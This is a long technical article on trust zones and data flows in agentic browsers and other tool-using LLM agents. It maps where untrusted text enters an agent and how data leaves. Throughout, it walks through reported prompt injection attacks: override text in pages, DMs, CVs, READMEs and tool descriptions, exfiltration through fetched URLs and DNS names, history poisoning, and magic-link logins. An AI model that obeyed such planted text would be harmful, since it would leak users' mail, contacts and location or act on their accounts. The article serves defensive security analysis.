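# Trust zones and data flows in tool-using LLM agents

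## Agents, browser sessions and trust boundaries: the background

An LLM agent is a program that runs a large language model (LLM), a neural network that continues text, in a loop with a set of tools. The model chooses a tool, the program runs it and returns the result, and the model chooses again. An agentic browser is a web browser with such an agent built in. The agent can read the pages that the user has open, follow links, fill in forms and press buttons. Examples include Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and the open-source BrowserOS. The agent carries data between places that have no reason to trust each other, such as a bank's website and a stranger's blog. Security engineers look for where that can go wrong by grouping the parts of a system into trust zones, drawing the data flows between the zones and examining each flow.

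A user is logged in to a mail site and a shop in the same browser. She opens an article with readers' comments on a third site and asks the browser's agent to summarise the page. Her request doesn't involve her mail or her orders, but the agent can access both. This is partly because of how agents work and partly because of what browser makers originally set out to prevent.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, takes apart the loop of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A browser agent has different tools but the same loop. For the summary it runs like this:

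1. The agent assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the definitions of the available tools and the user's request.
2. Software converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers that each stand for a piece of text. The model takes in this sequence and produces further tokens.
3. Those tokens form either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call. Here the model requests the tool that reads the current page.
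4. The agent runs the tool and appends its output, the text of the article and the comments, to the prompt.
5. The agent sends the longer prompt to the model. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model produces a message instead of a tool call.

The model acts on a web page only by emitting text that names a tool. Ordinary code then carries out the action, so a developer can add a check before it does.

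The prompt also keeps growing. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the previous one, unchanged, and the user's next message is sent with the whole conversation history. The context window limits how many tokens a model can take in one call, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a certain length. An email that the agent read early in the conversation may therefore still be in the prompt, whole or condensed, when the user has moved on to the shop. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this record the interaction history and bases much of its argument about browser security on it.

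### Instructions and data in one sequence

When the model runs, it receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the comments under the article as a single sequence of tokens. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes this as one continuous stream, which developers divide with role tags. A tag marks text as coming from the system, the user, the model or a tool, and training is supposed to teach the model how much authority each role carries. The model should use text from a tool to inform its answer but never follow it as a command. The tags are in the same sequence as the text they mark, not in a separate channel. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), an experiment on role labels, documents the tags model by model, and each is a short run of special tokens.

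Prompt injection is possible because text written by an outsider can reach the model, which may follow it as if it were an instruction. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) reports an early demonstration by Riley Goodside, who asked GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an order to ignore the request and print a taunt, and the model printed the taunt.

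In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the system and leaves text where the system will later read it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it. In the article example, anyone who can post a comment can write into the agent's prompt.

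The title of that post refers to an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which separate the command from the input so that the database never runs the input as a command. David C argues that nothing comparable exists for language models, because a model only predicts the next token and does not enforce a distinction between data and instructions. He prefers to call it an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged component that a less privileged party can manipulate into acting on its behalf, and he thinks the flaw may never be fully fixed. Training and markers can make an attack harder. For the remaining risk, he recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

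Ye and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation in models' internal states. They wrapped identical passages in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal state which tag surrounded a given token. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. When they applied it to text that sounded like a user but was inside a tool tag, it mostly classified the text as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send data out, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest. The method needs access to a model's internals, so applying the explanation to closed commercial models is a plausible extrapolation.

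### Sessions, origins and the same-origin policy

Browser makers faced a related problem long before agents existed. Web pages contain scripts, which are small programs that the browser runs. Scripts from every site a person visits run in the same browser that holds that person's logins.

When a user signs in, the site gives the browser a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser stores and attaches to later requests to that site. The site treats requests with a valid cookie as coming from the logged-in user. This logged-in state is called a session. The cookie identifies the browser that sent a request, but it doesn't prove that the user wanted to send it. In some circumstances, the browser attaches the cookie even when a page from another site triggered the request.

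Browsers keep sites apart by sorting pages by origin. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), the Internet standard on the subject, defines an origin as the combination of scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number (which identifies a service on a machine). Two addresses share an origin only if all three match. The addresses below come from Barth's examples.

| Address | Same origin as `http://example.com/`? | Reason |
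|---|---|---|
| `http://example.com/path/file` | Yes | Only the path differs |
| `http://example.com:80/` | Yes | 80 is the default port for http |
| `http://example.com:8080/` | No | Different port |
| `https://example.com/` | No | Different scheme and default port |
| `http://www.example.com/` | No | Different host name |
| `http://example.org/` | No | Different host name |

If the scheme were not part of the origin, an attacker who tampered with the unencrypted version of a site could use it to take control of the encrypted version.

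The same-origin policy prohibits a script on one origin from reading data that belongs to another. Wang and colleagues write it as a comparison of labels. The browser labels each script and each piece of data with the origin of its page. When a script on page *k* asks for data belonging to page *s*, the browser grants access only if origin(*k*) = origin(*s*). Scripts on the article's page therefore cannot read the user's inbox.

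The policy deliberately restricts reading across origins more than sending. As Barth explains, browsers generally stop a page from reading another site's data unless that site opts in, but they let the page send requests there, because blocking requests to other origins would also block ordinary links. A page may also display an image or a whole framed page from another origin without being able to read the frame's contents.

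Origins are also coarse. Barth mentions universities that put every student's web page on the same host, so pages by different authors share one origin. An article and the comments below it also share an origin despite having different authors.

Cross-site scripting (XSS) is a classic attack in which an attacker gets a script into a page of a site that the victim trusts, for example through a comment that the site fails to sanitize before displaying it. The browser runs the script under that site's origin, so the script can read what the victim sees there and send it to the attacker.

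In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), a malicious page makes the browser send a request to another site where the victim is logged in. The browser attaches the victim's cookie, so the site treats the request as genuine. The malicious page cannot read the reply, but the request may already have placed an order or changed the victim's password.

### Why the policy does not govern the agent

The browser compares origins when a script in one page requests data from another. An agent can carry data from a mail site to a shop without triggering that comparison.

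Suppose an agent opens the user's mail site. The browser attaches the cookie, the site returns the inbox, and the agent reads it through the browser's own access to the page. The text enters the agent's context, which in an ordinary design doesn't record which site text came from. The agent then opens a shop's site and types some of the inbox text into a form. The browser treats this as input to the shop's page, and the page submits the form to the shop's own server. The shop now has text from the user's inbox, even though each step was legitimate on its own.

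The policy was never meant to stop a person from copying text from one site and pasting it into another. Wang and colleagues distinguish manual flows, which the user performs and thereby authorises, from automated ones, which software performs without the user's explicit involvement. An agent blurs this distinction because it is software that performs the clicks and keystrokes a user would. If the user asks it to copy a delivery address from an email into the shop's order form, she has authorised the transfer, but not if the request comes from a comment under the article. The browser cannot distinguish these cases from the keystrokes alone, because they are identical.

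The problem can also arise without an attacker. Wang and colleagues describe a page that embeds a page from another origin in a frame. The user asks the agent to summarise the current page and put the summary into a text box on it. A script in the outer page could display the frame but not read its contents. The agent, however, may summarise everything visible and so put the framed site's data into the outer site's text box, although the user never asked for data to move between the sites.

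Chaikin and Sahib reported this weakness in Comet, a commercial browser, in *Agentic Browser Security* (August 2025). Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. When a user asked for a summary, Comet passed part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request, so instructions hidden in a page could steer an agent that held the user's privileges on every logged-in site. They called the same-origin policy "effectively useless" against this. That is true of the agent's own actions, but the policy still restricts scripts as before. A browser can therefore enforce the policy correctly while its agent leaks the user's email.

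### Diagrams, boundaries and zones

Security engineers usually look for such gaps on a data-flow diagram. Microsoft's training page *Data-flow diagram elements* lists the symbols: processes, which receive, change or redirect data; data stores; external entities, which are people or systems outside the designer's control; data flows, which show data moving between these elements; and trust boundaries, which mark where data passes from one trust zone to another.

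Definitions of a trust boundary differ. The *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the security interest group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), describes a trust boundary as separating domains that are each under a single authority. *Threat modeling the TRAIL of Bits way* (2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, gives a more practical definition. It places a trust boundary wherever security controls gate, or should gate, a connection between components, and it groups components that share boundaries into a trust zone.

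The definitions mostly agree, but they can differ when one company runs two websites. The W3C draft would let the sites share a domain because a single authority controls both. The Trail of Bits definition puts a boundary between them because the same-origin policy gates their traffic. The phrase "or should" is useful for agents because it lets an engineer draw a boundary between the mail site and the agent's context before any control exists, so the map shows where one is missing.

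Drawing a trust boundary on a diagram does not guarantee that anyone defends it. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* notes that Microsoft reserves a separate term, "security boundary", for boundaries it has committed to defending.

The choice of symbols also affects which data flows a diagram shows. W3C gives a worked diagram of the web in which a user drives a browser, and the browser looks up an address and then exchanges requests with a web server. The diagram shows the browser as one process with one data store and the user as a black box, even when a script or an AI acts as the user. This simplification is reasonable for teaching, but when an agent copies an email into a shop's form, the flow that matters happens inside the box marked "user" and the diagram doesn't show it.

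Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published in January 2026 after the firm assessed several agentic browsers, makes a finer division. It separates the agent's chat context, the third-party servers that run the model, the websites the user visits and the open network, and it sorts the unwanted transfers between them into four classes. The post names no products because the vendors had declined coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw and the vendor agree on when to publish, and because the firm considered the flaws common to agentic browsers in general. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat its tests on the same software.

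Trail of Bits likens prompt injection to cross-site scripting, because in both an outsider's data is treated as instructions. It likens the theft of data from a logged-in site to request forgery, because in both an outsider exploits the user's cookies. These comparisons seem to describe the effects well, but they are less helpful for finding defenses. A site can stop cross-site scripting by escaping the characters that would begin a script, but if David C is right, a prompt has no such characters to escape. Wang and colleagues also point out that a cross-site script runs inside the site whose data it steals, whereas the text that steers an agent into stealing the user's mail can be on an unrelated page.

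## The four trust zones

Trail of Bits finds four primary trust zones in a typical agentic browser. The chat context consists of the agent's loop, conversation history and local state, which all run on the user's side. Third-party servers contain the agent's server-side parts, most importantly the language model when another company provides it over the network. Browsing origins are the websites the user interacts with, and each one is a separate zone with its own private data. The external network is the wider internet, including attackers' websites and malicious documents.

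There are four kinds of trust zone, but usually more than four zones in total. A user who has her mail, a shop and an article open has at least five: the chat context, the model's server, the mail site, the shop and the external network. The article's site fits two definitions, because she interacts with it and it is also part of the wider internet. The definitions work best if sites are classified by whether they hold her private data. A site where she has an account is then a browsing origin, and a site that holds nothing of hers belongs to the external network. Some sites still fit both definitions. Many developers are permanently logged in to GitHub, for example, but anyone can publish short documents called gists there, and Trail of Bits put several of its malicious texts in gists.

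| Zone | What it holds | Who can write to it | Who can read it | What the user loses if an attacker controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat context | Instructions, conversation, tool results, local state | The user, the developer and the author of any text that a tool returns | The user (in part), the agent's software, and the model provider once the agent sends the prompt | Reliable answers, control of the agent's tool calls, and the secrecy of whatever the agent has read |
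| Third-party servers | Prompts and the model's replies | The agent's software and the provider | The provider | The secrecy of every prompt, and control of the tool calls, which come from the model's replies |
| Each browsing origin | The user's data and account on one site | The site's operator, the user, and other people if the site lets them post | The operator, and anyone or anything using the user's session, including the agent | The data on that site and the authority of the account, for example to buy things or send messages |
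| External network | Public pages, documents, attackers' servers | Anyone | Anyone, for public material; a server's operator, for requests sent to it | Nothing stored there; the harm comes from what enters or leaves the other zones |

The chat context's value to a thief changes during a conversation. Trail of Bits notes that chat data is not necessarily sensitive, and a chat containing only a public article isn't worth much. Once the agent has read the inbox, the chat context zone also contains the user's mail.

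In the server zone, an attacker or a dishonest provider could read the prompts or alter the model's replies. Even with an honest provider, text in the prompt can mislead the model. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026), a proposed defence for browser agents, assumes only the second problem. It treats the browser, the extension and the operating system as trusted, and it calls the model "semi-trusted" because the provider is not malicious but the model is still sensitive to what is in its prompt.

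Of the four zones, browsing origins have the firmest boundaries because the browser already enforces them. But Barth says this isolation is meant to stop malicious site operators from interfering with benign sites. It was not designed to distinguish between two authors on the same site.

### Other people's text on a trusted site

A direct message in the user's Instagram account is part of a browsing origin, even though a stranger may have written it. Trail of Bits sent an Instagram user a message containing instructions. When the user asked the agent to summarise the page or the last message, the agent followed those instructions and collected contact names or snippets of other messages.

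The hostile text came from a zone full of the user's own data, but Trail of Bits counts its arrival as INJECTION, the class for untrusted data that enters the chat context from the external network. That seems right because of who wrote the message, not where the agent found it. The stolen data may not change zones either. If the agent has a tool for interacting with the page, it can send the snippets from Instagram through Instagram's own chat, where the attacker can read them.

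Wang and colleagues' threat model distinguishes two kinds of attacker that the zone list does not: the owner of a page, who controls all of it, and a user, who controls only what the site lets them post, such as a Reddit comment. The user can attack without having a website, and the agent can't detect the danger from the page's address.

Web developers have long used separate domains to isolate content written by different people. Google (2023) describes how a site at example.com can serve its users' uploads from exampleusercontent.com, so that a malicious upload cannot affect the main site. This protects against scripts, but it doesn't protect an agent from misleading text. An agent that reads an inbox takes in a stranger's words with everything else on the page, and a misleading sentence is equally effective from any domain.

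Advertisements are harder to place because their zone depends on how the publisher embeds them. Some sit in an iframe, a frame that shows a document from another address. Such an advertisement has its own origin, which the browser tracks but the agent's software may not be able to see. *From Observations to Authorized Actions* (Ahn and Lee, 2026) tested this on Android, where agents commonly read the screen through the accessibility interface. Ahn and Lee served a host page and an embedded page from different ports on one machine, which gave the pages different origins. Scripts inside the frames reported both origins correctly, but the accessibility fields that Ahn and Lee inspected identified only the app displaying the page. A smaller test on an unmodified browser component gave the same result. An agent that relies on those fields cannot follow a rule such as "use the newspaper's text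 but not the advertiser's".

Comet also reads pages as an accessibility tree, according to *Perplexity Comet*, an analysis of the browser's code by the security company Zenity. But it gets the tree through Chrome's debugging interface, so the Android result may not apply to Comet. Chrome's own agent avoids part of the problem. Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that the browser leaves out frames whose origins are unrelated to the task, so the model never receives their text.

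Other advertisements arrive as scripts that the publisher loads directly into its page, and these have the publisher's origin. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in WebMCP, a draft W3C specification that lets web pages offer tools to agents. A site's own code, its advertising code and its analytics code can all register tools under the same origin. When each registering script was given an unforgeable credential for its own tools, the success rate of other scripts' attempts to remove or overwrite those tools fell from 100% to 0%. But an advertising script that registers its own tool receives an equally valid credential, and the browser can report only that the tool came from the site. An advertisement can therefore be a separate zone on one page and part of the trusted site on another, even though a person might see no difference between them.

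### History, files and memory

The browser, not any website, keeps the user's browsing history. Trail of Bits groups the history with the browsing origins, where an agent that reads excerpts of it brings private data into the chat context and an agent that adds entries changes the user's state. This grouping is convenient but understates the exposure, because a single read can reveal something about every site the user has visited. Zenity found that one of Comet's built-in extensions gives Perplexity's web app access to the history, the user's top sites and the content of tabs. A map with a separate zone for the browser profile (history, cookies and saved settings) would show that path clearly.

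Some agentic browsers automatically save the agent's page visits to the user's history, so an attacker who steers the agent can fill the history with pages the user never chose. Chrome now tags background pages its agent visited as agent actions, as Berschadski explains in *Future Mode Part 2* (2026).

Files on the user's machine don't clearly belong to any of the four zones. The same downloads folder can hold a private tax return and a possibly hostile PDF from a stranger. Trail of Bits names untrusted PDFs as a source of injected text and recommends treating files as separate origins. That would keep the two files apart but wouldn't show which one to distrust.

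According to Zenity, Comet's extension refuses to open addresses that begin with `file://`, which closes one route to the disk. SquareX, a browser security company, claimed that a hidden interface in Comet's agent extension provided another, allowing Perplexity's web page to reach local data and start programs without the user's control (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Blocking `file://` addresses protects local files only if every other route to them is also guarded.

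Some agents keep notes between chats. These notes may not belong in the chat context, even though it includes local state, because they outlast the conversation that produced them. If the agent saves a summary of the article and its comments, an instruction from one of the comments may be in the prompt next week, in a chat where no tool has fetched anything from outside.

Published models differ on where memory belongs. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, places it in a protected core with the reasoning engine. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) assumes that an attacker can write some of the records. In the conference talk *Every Component Passed Review*, security architect Schneider makes memory a separate zone and rates its trust as uncertain. In his example, a summary that one user of a shared system writes on Tuesday becomes context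 for another user on Friday. It is safer to assume that outsiders can write to memory, because even if the store is protected from tampering, the agent itself may already have saved a stranger's words there.

### Where the model and the loop run

If the model runs on the user's own machine, the third-party server zone mostly disappears. No provider receives the prompts, which removes one privacy risk. Prompt injection remains a risk because a local model also reads instructions and data as one sequence. The user also still depends on whoever supplied the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. In a white paper on threats to language models, Shostack draws a typical local system with the weights coming from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. A map of a local agent needs to show the weights arriving from outside, even if no data goes back.

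OODA Loop's *Perplexity’s Hybrid Compute splits sensitive tasks between cloud and local AI* describes one product that divides a task between a cloud model and a smaller one on the user's computer. Hybrid Compute, introduced in September 2026, relies on a classifier to catch the sensitive text that should stay local, so the control on this boundary is statistical. According to Perplexity's own figures, reported by Gear Live (2026), the classifier's recall, the share of sensitive material it finds, is about 0.97 on short passages and roughly 0.69 on documents longer than 10,000 characters. It would therefore miss about three in ten sensitive items in a long document.

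In Perplexity's Comet browser, by contrast, the agent's loop runs on the vendor's servers. Zenity found that the model there plans the task and sends an instruction to the browser's side panel, which forwards it to an extension. The extension opens a second connection to the servers, receives individual actions such as clicks and page reads, carries them out and returns the results.

The chat context is better defined by function, as everything the agent currently holds, wherever the software stores it. Trail of Bits defines it as client-side, including the agent's loop, but taken literally, that would leave Comet with hardly any chat context. Comet's chat context is largely on Perplexity's servers, so page text leaves the user's machine when it enters that zone. How much of it Perplexity then keeps is a separate question. Checks on the user's machine can still apply at the boundary between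 the servers and the extension. There, the extension blocks the agent from the browser's settings and password pages and from domains that Perplexity or the user has listed.

### Where data sits and who wrote it

A zone is defined by where data sits, which helps an engineer work out whose private data is at stake and which controls apply. But whether the agent should act on a piece of text often depends on who wrote it. In the hard cases, the direct message, the advertising script, the downloaded PDF and the saved note all sit somewhere the user has reason to trust, but an outsider may have written any of them.

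*What Guides the Agent?* (2026) instead divides the system by party. It treats the user as trusted, the providers of external context as untrustworthy, and the agent as honest but vulnerable. This easily classifies the Instagram message as untrustworthy, because its sender is an outsider. But the division is too coarse for databases and document repositories, which count as external context, so the user's own notes could be classified as just as untrustworthy as a stranger's message. It also doesn't show where the private data is.

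An agent should sometimes follow instructions that an outsider wrote, such as a project's setup guide when the user asks the agent to install the program by following it. Authorship alone therefore can't determine which instructions to trust. *ATrust* (2026) argues more generally that how far an agent should trust an external instruction depends on the user's intent, earlier interactions and the current state of the task. Its defence begins each task by trusting only the user's request and updates what it trusts as the agent works. This suits the setup guide better than a fixed list of what to trust would, but an attacker can try to influence each decision to extend trust.

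Ahn and Lee keep the source of data separate from permission to use it, and write the combination as a condition on an action *a*:

Allow(*a*) = SourceEligible(*a*) ∧ TaskAuthorized(*a*)

The symbol ∧ means "and". SourceEligible is true if the data in the action comes from a source that the policy accepts. TaskAuthorized is true if the user approved this use of the data, including the recipient and the operation. If the user asks the agent to copy her address from an email into a shop's order form, both conditions are true, because her mailbox is an accepted source and the shop is an approved recipient. If the agent instead put that address into a public comment, TaskAuthorized would be false. If it took the address from an advertisement and sent it to the shop, SourceEligible would be false, even though the shop is an approved recipient.

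The zone is therefore one of several attributes recorded for each piece of data. Attaching these attributes to parts of a page and keeping them attached is a separate technical problem.

### Other maps of the same system

Trail of Bits itself has used a coarser map. Perplexity hired the firm to audit Comet before its launch, and Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* divides the browser into two primary zones: the user's machine, with browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, with the chat and agent sessions. This map has a clear place for the history and the server-side loop, and it shows which tools move data off the machine. The auditors used it to find ways of stealing a user's Gmail messages. But it puts all the user's websites in the same zone, so it has no boundary between the mail site and a page that an attacker controls.

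*ToolMinimize* (2026), a privacy paper, draws boundaries between user and agent, between agent and tool, and between one agent and another. It calls the agent-tool boundary semi-trusted because a tool's operator is a separate company with its own data policies, and it notes that one request may trigger 5 to 20 tool calls. This highlights that the companies behind the tools also receive user data, which the four-zone list makes easy to overlook. The paper pays less attention to hostile text because its boundaries concern who receives the user's data.

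*AgentKernel* uses direction to divide the system into an input domain, a protected core and an output domain. This is a natural way to organise checks on what enters and what leaves. In a browser, though, the same shop belongs to both the input and output domains, because the agent reads its pages and places orders on it, and the user's session connects the two. *AgentKernel* also treats user instructions as untrusted by default, whereas *What Guides the Agent?* assumes that the user is trusted. Trusting the user is reasonable for a personal browser, but a customer-service agent takes requests from anyone.

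Systems with several agents need boundaries that a browser map usually omits. Schneider uses five zones: input surfaces, planning and reasoning, tool execution, memory and state, and communication between agents. His example is a customer-service system in which a triage agent reads customers' messages, a knowledge agent looks up documents, a transaction agent changes accounts and moves money, and a supervisor audits the others. A customer hides an instruction in a support ticket. The triage agent passes it along in an ordinary internal message, and the transaction agent acts on it because it treats the triage agent as authoritative. On the four-zone map, all four agents could fall inside one chat context, and the triage agent's message would cross no boundary.

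The omission may also come to matter for browsers, since Zenity found a command in Comet that starts nested automation tasks. Schneider's list has a gap too, because it puts emails, retrieved documents and the user's own prompts in the same input zone and does not separate one website's data from another's.

Trail of Bits' list puts both the loop that carries out tool calls and the history full of web text in the chat context zone. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, regards the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output ordinary software must check before anything runs. An engineer who wants to place that check between the model's reply and the tool has to draw a further boundary inside the chat context.

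Shostack maintains that ordinary data-flow diagrams can represent language models without any extension, and the maps above need no new symbols. The maps differ in what they separate, and the right choice depends on the harm being studied. For a browser where the user is logged in, the four-zone list has the advantage of keeping websites apart, but it needs additions for the browser profile, persistent memory and other agents where a product has them.

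### Email assistants and coding agents

The zones carry over to agents without a browser, except that something else has to take the place of browsing origins.

| Agentic browser | Email assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chat context | The request, retrieved emails, drafts | The request, files read, command output, tool descriptions |
| Third-party servers | The model provider, sometimes also the mail provider | The model provider |
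| Browsing origins | The mailbox, the calendar, connected document stores | Code repositories, credential files, cloud and package accounts |
| External network | Anyone who can send an email, and any server that a reply loads content from | Public code and documentation, and any server that a command can reach |

The mailbox is too broad to serve as a single trust zone for an email assistant, because anyone who knows the address can put text in it. Schneider describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, made public in June 2025, that depended on this. An email with invisible instructions stayed unopened until the user asked for a summary of recent messages. Copilot then retrieved it with the others, and the instructions led it to leak their content. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. The hostile email and the confidential ones came from the same store through the same retrieval step, and only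 the sender differed. A useful map would at least separate mail sent from within the user's organisation from mail sent from outside, although a colleague who forwards an outsider's message would still bring outside text into the internal group.

A coding agent on a developer's machine can reach several kinds of private store, usually with no equivalent of the same-origin policy between them. *When your user is an AI agent*, a personal essay by a developer of Chrome's tools for agents, puts the trust boundary at the machine, because the agent has the same access as any other program the developer runs. Connecting the agent to a browser doesn't restore the separation, because a program connected through Chrome's debugging protocol can read every cookie and run scripts in any tab. The machine is a sensible boundary only while one person uses it, since a shared build server or cloud-hosted browser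 may hold several people's sessions.

Untrusted text reaches a coding agent through material that developers use every day. *SoK* gives the example of a user who asks the agent to find a popular Python project and set it up. The project's README file contains a line telling the AI to download and run a program, and the agent may do so with its command-line tool. Once the project is downloaded, the README is on the developer's disk alongside their own files, so the agent can no longer tell from its location that a stranger wrote it.

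Tool descriptions are a less obvious way for untrusted text to enter the chat context. Many coding agents use the Model Context Protocol, a standard through which models find and call external tools, and each tool has a description that the model reads. Schneider shows a tool that checks a project for outdated packages, where the description includes a claim that a security audit requires the agent to read the project's secret configuration files and pass their contents to the tool. Because tool definitions are in the prompt from the start, a stranger's text can be in the context before the agent opens any files.

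## Tools as transfers between zones

Data usually moves between zones because the agent calls a tool. Trail of Bits sorts these movements into four classes, all of them into or out of the chat context.

| Class | From | To | An ordinary, wanted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | External network | Chat context | Reading a public article that the user wants to have in summary |
| CTX_IN (context in) | A browsing origin | Chat context | Looking up a delivery address in the user's mail |
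| REV_CTX_IN (reverse context in) | Chat context | A browsing origin | Entering that address in the user's account at a shop |
| CTX_OUT (context out) | Chat context | External network | Searching the web for the opening hours of a museum that the user named |

Copying the address from the mail site to the shop takes two transfers, CTX_IN and then REV_CTX_IN, because the address passes through the chat context. Reading the browser's history is also CTX_IN, and adding to it is REV_CTX_IN.

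Trail of Bits calls the four classes "trust zone violations". The name suits the attacks in its post, but a user might reasonably ask for any of the uses in the table, and an agent needs such transfers even to summarise an article. It is clearer to call every movement of data between zones a transfer, and to call it a violation only when the user or the system's policy did not authorise it. For example, copying the address into the shop's form is REV_CTX_IN whether the user or a comment under an article asked for it, but it is a violation only if the request came from the comment. An engineer can work out from a tool which transfers it can make, but not which of them will be violations.

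A tool makes an INJECTION transfer whenever it adds outside text to the chat context, even if the text is an accurate weather forecast. The name is easy to confuse with prompt injection, which happens only if the model follows the text as an instruction.

Counting transfers and counting violations can give different results. In the Instagram attack, the agent collected private data from the user's account, which is a CTX_IN transfer by the definition above. Trail of Bits lists only INJECTION and CTX_OUT for this attack, perhaps because the user had asked the agent to read her messages.

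The movement of data from the chat context to the model's servers has no class of its own. Trail of Bits mentions it only as the last step of CTX_IN, but public text and everything the user types are also sent to the servers. Labeling this movement would not help distinguish tools, since it follows every tool call. Still, an engineer who looks only for the four classes could omit it from the map.

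### What six common tools can move

The next table covers six tools of a browser agent that shares the user's session. "Yes" means the tool can cause the transfer, not that it always does.

| Tool | INJECTION | CTX_IN | REV_CTX_IN | CTX_OUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the current page | Yes: outsiders may have written the page or the comments on it | Yes, if the page is behind a login | No: the tool reads only what the browser has already loaded | No, for the same reason |
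| Fetch an address with the user's cookies | Yes: the reply may be an outsider's text | Yes: the cookies bring back the logged-in version of the page | Yes: opening a link can log the user in or add to her history | Yes: the address itself can carry data |
| Search the browsing history | Yes: sites choose the titles of their pages | Yes: the history is private | No: a search leaves the history as it was | No, if the search runs on the user's machine |
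| Search the web | Yes: strangers write the results | Yes, if the search engine personalises results | Yes, if the search engine saves the query to the user's account | Yes: the query leaves the browser |
| Click and type | Yes, if the tool returns the changed page | Yes, if that page is behind a login | Yes: a click can place an order | Yes: the click or the typed text can reach an outsider's server |
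| Open an attached file | Yes: a stranger may have written it | Yes, if it contains the user's data | No: opening it changes nothing in her accounts | No: opening it sends nothing that the agent chose |

Fetching a web page sends data out as well as bringing it in. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a website receives the full address a visitor requests and commonly logs it. An agent that opens `https://attacker.example/leak/John` therefore gives the site's owner the name John, whatever the page contains. *Gemini Browsing Tool*, a report by the security company Tenable, describes how a crafted prompt could make the browsing tool in Google's assistant Gemini put the user's saved information and location into the address it requested. Earlier fixes had restricted leaks through images and ordinary links, but not through the browsing tool.

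*Unsafe by Flow* (2026), which analyzes the code of servers that offer tools to agents, treats a fetch call as a point where data leaves and the text of the reply as a source of outside content.

A list of permitted sites does not remove the CTX_OUT mark. Trail of Bits had an agent request non-existent addresses such as `leaked-data.wikipedia.org`, which were allowed because Wikipedia was on the list. Before a browser contacts a site, it looks up the site's name with a name server, and anyone who can see that lookup unencrypted can read the name and any data in it.

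The requested address also doesn't reliably show where the reply comes from. In its audit of Comet, Trail of Bits set up a page that told the agent to collect several fragments of text from the attacker's site. The address of the first fragment redirected to Gmail, so the agent received the user's mail. Software that checked only the requested address would have recorded this CTX_IN transfer as an INJECTION transfer.

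Fetching has the REV_CTX_IN mark because some links change something when a browser opens them. For example, some services email users a "magic link" that logs in whoever opens it. Trail of Bits put a magic link for an attacker's account on a web page. When the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent opened the link and silently logged her in to that account, where she might later enter private information, thinking the account was her own. If the tool ran without the user's cookies and history, it would lose its CTX_IN and REV_CTX_IN marks but keep the other two.

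The browsing history is private, but outsiders supply part of its text. A site's author writes the page title that the browser saves, so a title can contain instructions that reach the agent days later. Tenable's *Gemini Search Personalization Model* describes a more direct route, in which a malicious web page used a script to add search queries to a visitor's history. Gemini later read the history to personalise its answers and treated the planted queries as trusted context, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gemini Trifecta Highlights Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection*. Both Gemini flaws have since been fixed, as Tenable's *The Trifecta* notes, but any agent that reads the history still takes in text from outsiders.

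Web search can reveal facts about users that they never typed. Trail of Bits had an agent search for nearby restaurants and name the city that appeared most often in the results, which revealed the user's location. The query can also carry data to website owners, as well as to the search company. The same researchers combined leaked data with very unusual search terms and watched for those terms in Google Search Console, which shows site owners which searches led to their pages. OpenAI's check for information about to reach a third party covers searches in its Deep Research tool as well as page visits.

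CTX_IN starts from a browsing origin, so its mark for an attached file fits a file from a message on the user's mail site. It applies to a tax return on her disk only if the map treats files as origins. The "no" under CTX_OUT holds even for a document that loads an image from the internet. The request reveals to the image's server that someone opened the file, but it carries nothing from the chat context because the file's author fixed the address in advance.

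### Why one click has no fixed class

Click and type has all four marks, partly because the tools return page content. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper on securing browser agents, describes how the click and typing tools in a common toolkit return an updated snapshot of the page when they finish. The agent can therefore take in a stranger's text or the user's messages without calling a separate reading tool.

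The outgoing effects of a click are harder to determine. A click may follow a link within the site, make the browser contact another site, or delete an account. The result depends on the element and the scripts the page has loaded, and some of it happens on the site's servers. The agent's software receives only a request to click an element such as `e12`, a button that the page's author has named "Submit".

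Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing*, reach the same conclusion starting from a concern about reliability. In their example, one click opens the departure-date calendar on an airline's site. A user thinks of the task as searching for flights, but nothing in the click itself connects it to that search.

Zverev and colleagues sort sixteen browser tools from Playwright, Microsoft's browser automation software, by whether each tool can send data and whether it can perform a consequential action, meaning one that uses the authority of the user's account. When they are unsure of a tool's effect, they assume the more dangerous case.

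| Group of tools | Can send data | Can use the account's authority |
|---|---|---|
| Observing: take a snapshot of the page, wait, manage open tabs, read console messages, list network requests, inspect one request | No | No |
| Filling in: complete form fields, select an option, type without submitting | Yes | No |
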